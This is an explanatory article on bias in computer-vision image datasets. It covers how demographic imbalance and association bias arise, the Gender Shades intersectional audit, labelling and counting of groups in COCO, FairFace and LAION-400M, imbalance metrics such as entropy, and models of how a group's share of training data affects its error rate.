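# Bias in image datasets: how imbalance reaches trained models, and how intersectional audits find it

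## What bias in an image collection means

Bias in an image dataset is a systematic skew in which people and things its photographs show, how they are shown, or how they are labeled. Researchers and companies use image datasets to train computer vision models, which are programs that take in a picture and return information about it, such as the name of an object, a caption, or a guess at a person's age. Several well-known datasets contain more men than women and far more light-skinned faces than dark-skinned ones. A model trained on such a dataset can make more mistakes about the people the dataset rarely shows, or repeat the stereotypes in its pictures. Neither problem is inevitable, and much of the research examines when they occur.

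### How a model learns from photographs

A developer starts with a large set of images, each paired with a label such as "bicycle" or "smiling". The model uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a guess. A loss function scores how far each guess is from the label, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average score. Training on captioned images works similarly, with text as the target. In one common method, the model has to match each photograph in a batch with its own caption.

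Training lowers the average loss over a set of images, so each group's share of those images matters. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the goal as finding the function f that minimises E[J(f(x), y)], where x is an image, y its label and J the loss, and the average is over the distribution of the training examples. A group that makes up a fraction p of the images and has average loss L contributes p × L to this average. Halving the loss on a group with 5% of the images therefore lowers the average much less than halving it on a group with 60%. The model also has fewer examples of the smaller group to learn from. Suresh and Guttag point out that representative sampling does not solve this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfectly random sample, and the model will probably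 still be less reliable for it.

Developers test the finished model on a test set, a collection of images kept out of training. A skewed training set can make the model work worse for some people, and a skewed test set can hide that problem. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) gives the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face recognition. By one estimate, it was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. The developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. An overall score like this can hide a high error rate for a small group. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the people, so a classifier that misjudged a third of them and nobody else would still score about 98.5%.

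### Selection, framing and labels

*A survey on bias in visual datasets* (Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) divides bias in image data into selection bias, framing bias and label bias.

Fabbrizzi and colleagues define selection bias as any disparity or association that arises from the way subjects came to be in the dataset. They avoid the common statistical definition, a departure from the population of interest, because a face dataset can match a population's ethnic make-up and still give poor results for some groups in it. Compilers of face datasets often run a face-detection program over a huge store of web photographs and keep the pictures in which it finds a face. If the program misses dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, those faces are lost before anyone has looked at them. Choosing sources because they are easy to reach has similar effects. *Statistical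 Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists search engines and older datasets among these sources, and adds that people who volunteer to take photographs may differ from the population in where they live and in socio-economic status. As a result, large datasets differ enough that neural networks can easily tell which one a picture came from, a 2024 finding that *Understanding Bias in Visual Datasets* takes as its starting point.

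Framing bias comes from how a picture was composed, cropped or edited. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite a study by Heuer and others of the photographs that major US news sites ran with articles about obesity between 2002 and 2009. The photographs left out the heads of 59% of the obese people, compared with 6% of the people who were not overweight. They showed only the abdomen for 52% of the obese people and none of the others. A dataset could contain equal numbers of both groups and still have this difference in framing.

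Label bias means that labels are wrong when judged against some ground truth, or that their categories are ill-defined. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes an example of the first problem in facial-expression datasets. Chen and Joo compared the labels in widely used datasets with facial action units, which are objective indicators of muscle movement, and found that the labelling differed between women and men, particularly for happiness and anger. Race labels have the second problem, because there is no agreed list of human races. At best, the person in the photograph has chosen the label. More often, an annotator or a program has assigned it from appearance, which makes it a perceived label. Most of the counts and error rates in this literature are based on perceived labels of gender, race or skin tone.

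### Counts, associations and errors

Bias in an image dataset can mean two things. Representational imbalance means that different groups appear in unequal numbers of images. Association bias means that a group appears with some objects, settings or words more often than expected from its overall share of the images. In an audit described by Fabbrizzi and colleagues, Dulhanty and Wong ran automatic face, age and gender recognisers over ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Men made up about 58% of the people, which is a representational imbalance. The audit also found associations, with men making up 89% of the people in the category "bulletproof vest" and women 83% in the category "lipstick". These percentages are rough because the gender recogniser was itself biased, as Dulhanty and Wong acknowledged. Adding pictures of women until the overall split reached 50–50 would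 remove the imbalance but could leave the association between women and lipstick unchanged.

A performance disparity is a difference between groups in a model's error rate or another stated measure. The measure has to be stated because groups can differ on one measure but not on another. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Recall is the share of cases with the feature that the model detects. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the feature that the model flags as having it. Suppose a smile detector runs on 100 women and 100 men, and 60 people in each group are smiling.

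| | Smiles caught | Unsmiling faces flagged | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 84% | 80% | 10% |
| Men | 56 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 84% | 93% | 30% |

By accuracy there is no disparity at all. By recall the detector serves women worse, and by false positive rate it serves men worse.

Imbalance in the data is one possible source of such gaps. Fabbrizzi and colleagues cite a 2012 study of face recognition in which Klare and others concluded that imbalance does not explain every difference. Some groups may be harder to recognise even with balanced training data, for instance because hairstyles or make-up vary more within them.

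### Groups that share two attributes

The groups discussed so far (women, men, and people with darker skin) are each defined by a single attribute, which can hide differences within the group. The classic statement of this problem is a legal article, Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which introduced the term intersectionality. Crenshaw criticised what she called the single-axis framework of US antidiscrimination law, under which courts treated race and sex as separate categories. She argued that, in practice, Black men's experience defined race discrimination and white women's experience defined sex discrimination, so Black women were protected only where their experience coincided with one or the other.

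One case Crenshaw discusses is a suit by five Black women against General Motors over a "last hired-first fired" layoff rule at its St. Louis plant. They said the rule carried forward the effects of earlier discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), held that they could sue for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It then found no sex discrimination, partly because the company had been hiring women for years, but Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim so that the plaintiffs could join another suit against the company over race alone.

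*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the decision on appeal by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, gives the employment figures. Before 1970, the plant employed women in its seat and upholstery room, but none of them were Black, and its only Black woman employee was a janitor. By late 1973, it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. The layoffs of January 1974 included all of them except the janitor. The appeal judges did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning. They upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part of the case back, so the 1976 opinion is more useful as an illustration of a simple counting error than as a statement of the law. A tally of women employees showed that the plant hired women, but not whether it hired Black women.

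Error rates can mislead in the same way. An intersectional group consists of people who share values on two or more attributes at once, such as darker-skinned women. Take a test set of 400 faces, 100 in each of four such groups, and a model that makes these errors:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Women | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
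| Both | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

An auditor would find a 15% error rate for both men and women, and for both lighter and darker skin. But the error rate for lighter women and darker men is five times that of the other two groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) constructed the same pattern with a classifier that gives a positive result only to Black men and white women, so that each race and each sex gets positive results half the time. Such exact cancellation is contrived, but Kearns and colleagues also found similar fairness violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets.

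Darker women are among the best-served people in the table, which shows that an auditor can't assume in advance which intersectional group fares worst. Checking intersections also takes more work, since two genders, six skin types and nine age bands already make 108 groups. For this reason, Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) built *FAIRVIS*, a tool that helps an auditor search a model's predictions for the groups on which it performs badly.

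Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models. Young Black women appeared with an average probability of 1.3%, a quarter of the rate expected from an unbiased generator. Audits that examine gender, race or age separately do not capture this gap. The study relied on perceived gender, race and age, as labelled by a classifier named after FairFace, an image set designed to remedy racial imbalance.

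### The Gender Shades study

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, made intersectional testing familiar in computer vision. They wanted to test programs that classify a face as female or male, but the existing benchmarks were poorly suited to this because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark made for gender and age classification. So they built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had high proportions of women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

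Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels. They based the gender labels on names and titles as well as appearance. For skin type, they used dermatology's six-point Fitzpatrick scale and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The finished set contained 21.3% darker women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

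In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates, as shares of each group's faces that the product misclassified, were:

| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
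| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Here, unlike in the 400-face example, comparisons by sex alone or skin alone did reveal gaps, but they gave a poor idea of which groups the errors affected. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces overall, yet its error rate was lowest for darker men.

Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether differences between the photographs might explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. They repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which were more even in quality. Darker women again had the highest error with all three products, from 23.8% to 36.0%, so photo quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. None of the products made errors on the lighter women, but only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were in that group, which makes the result weak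 evidence of how the products would perform on a larger one.

The study could not establish why the products failed. The companies' documentation did not describe their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training images, but they could not check this. Fabbrizzi and colleagues nonetheless cite the results as an example of dataset imbalance damaging performance, which is more than the study can support. The study includes a dataset audit, which examines who appears in IJB-A and Adience, and a model audit, which compares three products' results across groups. It does not link the two, because the audited datasets were benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies knew whether the products had been trained on them or on anything similar.

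Anyone who wants to repair a model needs to know whether its disparities come from an imbalance in the dataset. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. Her colleague, whose model rates job candidates and seldom favours women, also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes. His labels are human ratings used as a proxy for qualification, and the new ratings are skewed in the same way as the old ones. Counting the women in each dataset would have revealed the first problem but not the second. These examples leave open how often a disparity found by a dataset audit predicts one that a model audit would find.

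## Who appears in COCO, FairFace and other image collections

To count the groups in a dataset, auditors need a group label for each person, which web photographs rarely include. They can ask the people in the pictures, pay annotators to judge by appearance, or train a classifier to imitate the annotators. The choice affects how reliable the counts are.

### How people in photographs get their labels

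People know their own gender and ancestry better than an onlooker does, but a dataset's makers can ask only people they can identify. Sony asked the people pictured in FHIBE, an image set for testing models. It contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Participants had to give their ancestry by world region, according to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). They could add a sub-region and choose more than one answer. According to Nature Asia, FHIBE's makers compared it with 27 existing datasets and found that it held more self-reported information, but they also found it challenging and expensive to create.

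For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label people in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of captioned photographs. Each worker saw a person marked by a box and chose male or female and one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, or answered "unsure". Three workers labelled each person, and the majority decided. Every batch of 50 images included five hidden checks with previously agreed answers, and only workers who got those right could submit.

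Of the workers who described themselves, 77.1% were white and 63.2% were male. To test whether a worker's race affected the labels, Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had labelled the same person. The two workers disagreed by almost one step on average on the six-step skin-type scale, whether they were of the same race (0.870) or different races (0.857). The comparison gives no sign that race affected the labels, although the hidden images may have screened out some workers who would have judged differently.

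Some earlier researchers had inferred gender from words such as "man" and "woman" in COCO's captions instead of using annotators. Of the 5,413 images labelled this way, Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed with the label for 66.3% and contradicted it for only 1.4%. They judged that the remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both women and men. The captions gave the right label for only 3,591 of the 10,780 images that the annotators could label.

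LAION-400M contains 400 million web images paired with their accompanying text, too many to label by hand. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) therefore trained classifiers for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. Three AI models that accept both images and text labelled millions of sample pictures, and the classifiers learned mainly from examples on which all three agreed. On held-out examples, the gender classifier reproduced 97.2% of the labels and the race classifier 87.4%. These figures measure only how closely the classifiers matched the three models, so Girrbach and colleagues also asked two people to label 648 of the images.

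They measured agreement on race with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. If p_o is the share of images on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of faces White and 10% non-White. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of faces. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

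In the LAION-400M study, the average kappa was 0.638 between a human and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. If the seven race groups and the "unclear" option were all equally common, these values would correspond to agreement on about 68% and 70% of images. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as often as another person did, but agreement this low means the race labels themselves are unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues add that their two annotators agreed more than annotators in other studies because the classifier's labels had guided the choice of images.

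Annotators often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. Such mislabeling distorts the counts of small groups most. If a classifier wrongly moved 3% of a group that made up 28% of a dataset into a group that made up 1%, the smaller group would appear almost twice its actual size. Gender labels were more consistent. The classifier and the annotators never confused male with female, and they differed mainly over whether a picture was clear enough to label.

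Researchers also disagree about whether to label race. Fabbrizzi and colleagues think that skin type or measured skin reflectance would probably be more accurate than a category as vague as race. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) chose to label race in *FairFace*. They argue that lighting changes how dark a person's skin looks, that skin colour varies widely within a group, and that it does not help distinguish East Asian from White faces. One audit may therefore count "darker-skinned" people and another "Black" people, so their figures are not interchangeable.

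### Measuring imbalance

The simplest measure of representational imbalance is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest. It ignores every group in between. Entropy uses all the groups. If p_g is the share of images that show group g, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g,

which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum, ln R, when R groups have equal shares. Few people have a feel for entropy values, so Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, recommend converting them with exp(H). Ecologists call the result the effective number of species. For a dataset, it is the number of equally sized groups that would give the same entropy.

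IJB-A, the government face benchmark, is 59.4% lighter men, 20.2% lighter women, 16.0% darker men and 4.4% darker women. Its imbalance ratio is 59.4 / 4.4 = 13.5. Its entropy is about 1.06, and exp(1.06) is about 2.9, so it is as diverse as a dataset with 2.9 equal groups. The same calculation for Adience and for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark gives:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Imbalance ratio | Effective number of groups |
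|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 1.4 | 4.0 |

IJB-A is nearly twice as imbalanced as Adience by the ratio, but the two are almost the same by the effective number. Adience has two large groups and two small ones, while IJB-A has one very large group, two medium-sized ones and one very small one. Someone worried about darker-skinned women would learn more from their 4.4% share of IJB-A than from either summary.

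Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried these measures on 20 datasets of facial expressions, labelling age, race and gender with a classifier trained on FairFace. The ratio failed badly on JAFFE, which shows only ten Japanese women. Its largest gender group is also its smallest, so the ratio is 1, which indicates perfect balance. The ratio was also erratic for race and age, where one tiny group can determine the result. Most of the other measures ranked the datasets in a similar order.

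Race was the most imbalanced attribute in these datasets and gender the least. In the three most balanced datasets, the effective number of race groups was at least 3.6 out of a possible seven, and the effective number of age groups was at least 5.7 out of nine. The race figures are rough, partly because a model trained on FairFace identified only about a quarter of the Latino faces in photographs from other sources as Latino.

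A different calculation measures association bias by comparing the number of images of a group in a category with the number expected if group and category were unrelated. In a dataset of 1,000 faces with 400 women and 300 happy faces, the expected number of happy women is 400 × 300 / 1,000 = 120. If there are 180, women are over-represented among the happy faces by 50%. A statistic called Cramér's V combines such differences across the whole dataset into a score from 0 (no association) to 1.

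By this measure, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found only weak or medium associations between expressions and age, race or gender. Datasets of photographs taken in laboratories had the most unequal group sizes but almost no association, because each volunteer usually posed every expression. Datasets gathered by web search had more even group sizes but stronger associations of expression with gender or age.

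### People in COCO

Zhao and colleagues labelled the 2014 validation set of COCO, which has 40,504 images. They kept people whose box covered at least 5,500 pixels, since annotators could not judge smaller figures, and this left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Many of them still had no usable label. Workers were unsure of the gender of 26.6% and reached no consensus on another 2.2%. For skin tone, 30.9% of people ended up as neither lighter nor darker, as *Gender Shades* defined those groups. The percentages therefore depend on whether those people are in the denominator:

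| | Share of all 28,315 people | Share of people with a label for that attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 47.4% | 67% |
| Female | 23.7% | 33% |
| Lighter skin | 61.0% | 88% |
| Darker skin | 8.1% | 12% |

COCO shows two men for every woman and 7.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one. The two darkest skin types, V and VI, together account for 3.6% of the people.

Only 226 of the 15,762 images, or 1.4%, mainly show a darker-skinned woman. Images of lighter-skinned men are about 23 times as common. Most of this gap comes from two separate shortages, of women and of darker-skinned people, whose effects multiply. Women are the main subject of 25.7% of the images of lighter-skinned people. At that rate, the roughly 1,100 images of darker-skinned people would include about 280 of women. The actual number is a fifth lower, which suggests a further shortage specific to darker-skinned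 women, though a much smaller one than the other two.

Zhao and colleagues also found that lighter-skinned people appear more often indoors and with furniture, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors and with vehicles. All these figures come from COCO's validation set. Developers train models on a separate part of COCO, which Zhao and colleagues assume has a similar make-up.

### Older face datasets

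Older face datasets are no more balanced by race than COCO, even though they were built to show people and COCO was built to show everyday scenes. Kärkkäinen and Joo compared the racial make-up of these face datasets, using published figures where they existed. For the rest, they had annotators label 3,000 random faces from each dataset. Most of the datasets were predominantly White, especially those built from photographs of celebrities or politicians. Kärkkäinen and Joo also cite an earlier estimate that about 80% of the faces in most large datasets have lighter skin.

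A sample of 3,000 is large enough to establish that kind of majority. If 80% of the sample is White, the sampling margin of error is only about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The sample is much less informative about rare groups. A group that makes up 1% of the sample appears only 30 times, and its share of the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

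Gender was more even, with men making up 40% to 60% of the faces in most of the datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild is an exception, with men making up well over 60%. Adience is 52% women, so a developer who checked only its gender split would miss its shortage of darker-skinned people.

Much of this imbalance comes from how the photographs were collected. Public figures are convenient because many pictures of them exist and their names are known, but Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that politicians tend to be older than most people, that actors may be more attractive, and that professional photographers usually take the pictures. Some dataset makers instead searched the web for phrases such as "Asian boy". This can increase the number of Asian faces, but a search engine may return stereotypical examples or celebrities.

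### FairFace and what racial balance leaves out

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to correct the shortage of non-White faces. It contains 108,501 images, mostly from YFCC100M, a huge public collection of material from Flickr. They started with the US Census Bureau's race categories and divided Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. They also separated Middle Eastern from White, and treated Latino as a race, although many people regard it as an ethnicity. They dropped the categories for Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. This left White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

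To balance the dataset by race, Kärkkäinen and Joo first ran a face detector on the whole Flickr collection and had annotators label a random 7,125 of the faces it found. They used these labels to estimate the racial make-up of the photographs from each country. They then took more images from countries that would supply the missing groups, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

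Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled the race, gender and age group of each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, three more workers labelled the image, and the researchers discarded it if the new workers could not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image for which the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

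This procedure gave the seven race groups similar numbers of images. However, discarding faces that annotators disagreed about removed people whose appearance does not fit one category, so the groups probably look more distinct in FairFace than in real life. Choosing images by country may also have linked race to location. If most White faces come from Europe and the United States and most Southeast Asian faces come from elsewhere, clothes, backgrounds and cameras may also differ between the groups. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) describes the Flickr collection as skewed towards the United States and towards users who upload far more than others. Sampling by country counters the first skew, but Kärkkäinen and Joo mention no limit on the number of faces per user.

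FairFace's largest remaining imbalance is in age. The paper's full title describes the dataset as balanced in "Race, Gender, and Age", but the sampling procedure adjusted only race. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted 25,598 images of people aged 20 to 29 and 842 of people over 70 among the 86,744 images in the training split.

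FairFace's seven races, nine age bands and two genders make 126 intersectional groups. If they were all the same size, each would have about 688 images. The largest, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972, and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22. The imbalance ratio is therefore 135, compared with 30 for age alone. Images of people over 70 are scarce overall, with 842 spread across 14 combinations of race and gender, an average of 60 each.

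To study what information existing image models encode about these groups, Krug and Stober limited each group to 640 images, which reduced the imbalance but added no images to the small groups. For one test, they used up to 128 images from each group and set aside a tenth of them to check the results, so the check for Middle Eastern women over 70 relied on about two photographs.

Balancing all 126 groups would be difficult. Cutting each group to 22 images would leave 2,772, about 3% of the training split. Raising each to 2,972 would require about 288,000 more photographs, many of them of old people, who are scarce on Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that nobody can balance every combination of attributes in photographs taken outside a laboratory, and they say that FairFace reduces the bias of earlier datasets without removing it. That description is fair, as long as users do not take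 "balanced" to mean balanced at the intersections.

### People in LAION-400M

Developers have used LAION-400M to train models that match images with text. Its makers distribute the images as web addresses, and some of the images have since disappeared. Girrbach and colleagues worked with a copy from September 2022 that contained about 376 million images. They used a detection program to draw boxes around people, then removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. An annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the program had boxed something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

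About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and the rest are unclear or contain both. This is a smaller gender imbalance than COCO's. White people appear in about 28% of the boxes, four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appear in only a small fraction.

The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear" for race. It labelled 28% White, which is well over half of the boxes that received a race label, so the 28% figure would be misleading without the size of the unclear category. Some of the unclear boxes show no visible cue, such as those where the person is seen from behind, but the classifier also chose "unclear" more often than the human annotators did. When Girrbach and colleagues accepted only its more confident labels, the White share rose further. The counts for the other groups evidently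 depend more on less certain labels.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked for associations in the captions. They collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "suspect", and left out those with unclear or mixed labels. For each group, they compared its share of these images with its share of the whole dataset:

Δ = (share of crime-captioned images / share of all images) − 1.

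| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so a group with 2% of all images and a Δ of +206% would have about 6% of the crime-captioned ones. The word search also doesn't identify a person's role. Someone in a picture captioned with "arrest" could be a suspect, a police officer or a bystander, and "battery", another of the 63 words, can also mean a power source. The results therefore show which groups appear in pictures with crime-related words in their captions, but not how often a caption accuses the person pictured. A model that learns to match pictures with words is still trained on these pairings.

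A sentiment-scoring program gave a similar result for captions in general. Excluding captions it scored as neutral, it rated 33% of captions for images of men as negative, compared with 21% for images of women. Images of Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any race group, at 40%.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at 14 intersectional groups, using AI-written descriptions of each person. The topics most distinctive of Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, while those for Black men included basketball and assault or injury. For White women, they included pregnancy and flowers, and the researchers interpreted such everyday topics as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. This evidence is weaker than the caption counts because the model that wrote the descriptions may have added its own stereotypes.

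### What surveys of image datasets conclude

Researchers who survey the field agree that imbalance is normal. Fabbrizzi and colleagues conclude that no dataset is free of bias and that makers should disclose their datasets' biases. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, write that under-representation is almost guaranteed unless someone plans the collection to reach every group. They note that most developers work with "found data" that other people gathered for other purposes. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* reaches a similar conclusion about arbitrarily collected images, and questions whether any dataset made by people could reflect the full complexity of the visual world.

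These general arguments about how people collect data make it very likely that a given dataset is skewed, but finding out by how much and against whom requires counting. Fabbrizzi and colleagues call the methods for this relatively simplistic, since most researchers only check whether a protected attribute is balanced or how it is distributed across other features. These checks also depend heavily on labels. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) automated a broader set of them, but a tool cannot recover a label that annotators can't agree on.

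Researchers have also concentrated on a small number of datasets. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a list of 28 computer vision datasets that appeared in fairness research between 2014 and May 2021. The list includes COCO, FairFace, Adience and IJB-A, but also several datasets with no photographs of people, such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The evidence is therefore strongest for broad claims about well-known public datasets. The excess of men and lighter-skinned people in COCO is far too large for labelling errors to explain, and the evidence that most faces in older face datasets are White is similarly strong. Exact shares for small race groups are much less certain, particularly where a classifier assigned the labels. None of these counts cover the private collections that companies use.

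### What a dataset should match

A dataset is imbalanced only relative to some target, and researchers disagree on what that target should be. Kärkkäinen and Joo aimed for equal shares. Entropy and the imbalance ratio use the same target, since both give their best score when all groups are the same size. A dataset that exactly matched the population of a country where 90% of people belonged to one group would score badly on both.

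Equal shares provide the same number of examples of every group, however few of its members live in a particular place. But the result depends on how the dataset's makers define the groups. With FairFace's seven races, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people together make up three-sevenths of the images, or 43%. If FairFace had kept "Asian" as a single category, there would have been five races, and the same people would have made up 20% of a dataset that was still perfectly balanced.

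Matching a dataset to a population avoids that problem, because merging or splitting categories does not change how many people of each kind the dataset contains. But small groups still have few images, which was Suresh and Guttag's objection to relying on representative samples. Shahbazi and colleagues treat matching the dataset to the people on whom a system will be used as only a first step. It makes the system's average performance predictable but does not protect small groups.

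For a test set, much of this conflict disappears. An auditor can collect enough people from every group to measure each error rate, and then calculate the overall rate for any population by weighting the groups. Microsoft's gender classifier made errors on 6.3% of the Pilot Parliaments portraits, where the four groups of skin tone and gender are of similar size. If its error rate for each group stayed the same, its overall error on a set with IJB-A's make-up would be

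0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%.

Both totals are correct for their own mix of people, and both come from the same group rates. Equal shares are therefore a sensible default for testing, as long as the auditor reports each group's rate along with the total.

A training set can't be adjusted this way after training, because its mix of images has already shaped the model. The target mix depends on whether the developer cares most about the average person or the group the model serves worst, and on how much adding images of a group would help.

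A system's users are not always the people its model has to recognise, so matching a dataset to the users may not be enough. The Berkeley Driving Dataset contains scenes from only four US cities, and Fabbrizzi and colleagues expect a car trained on it to perform worse in cities that look different. Even a dataset that perfectly matched the owners of such cars could leave out many of the pedestrians the cars have to detect.

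## How a group's share of the training data affects its error rate

A model usually makes fewer mistakes about a group after training on more examples of it, but the improvement is large for some groups and almost zero for others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain this by splitting a group's expected error into variance, bias and noise.

Variance is error that comes from the particular examples in the training set. With 50 photographs of older women, a few unusual ones can change what the model learns, and a different 50 would produce a noticeably different model. With 5,000 photographs, the unusual ones matter much less. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is error that remains because the type of model is too simple for the pattern in a group, as when a straight line fits one group's data well and another's badly. Noise is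 error that no model could avoid with the information it receives, for instance because a disease leaves no visible trace on a scan.

Adding examples of a group mainly reduces variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires different information, such as a second scan or a blood test. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error on both only if it receives more information or performs worse than the best possible model on at least one of them.

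In tests on income, hospital deaths and book reviews, but not images, a group's error fell quickly with the first examples and then levelled off. In each case, the error followed a curve of the form α × n^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples and δ is the level the error approaches.

### A formula for a group's error

That curve considers each group alone, but developers usually train one model on everybody. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore added a term for the whole training set. If the set has n examples, of which n_g come from group g, the group's risk (its average loss on new examples) is approximately

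risk = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

The term with σ² shrinks as the number of training examples from the group grows, and p sets how quickly. The term with τ² shrinks as the whole training set grows, whatever its mix of groups, and reflects what the groups have in common, such as the general layout of a face. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much of this kind of data is added. All of these values can differ between groups.

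At one extreme, a developer trains a separate model for each group, and τ is 0 because one group's images have no effect on another group's model. At the other, group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it as irrelevant, so σ is 0 and the group's allocation (its fraction of the training set) does not affect its error rate.

Most cases lie in between. Take a training set of 10,000 images, with σ² and τ² both 1, p and q both 0.5, and δ at 0.05:

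| Group's allocation | Its own images | σ² term | τ² term | δ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.070 |

Raising the group's share of the training data from 10% to 50% lowers its risk by about a fifth. Raising the share to 100%, which doubles the group's images, lowers the risk by only another 0.004.

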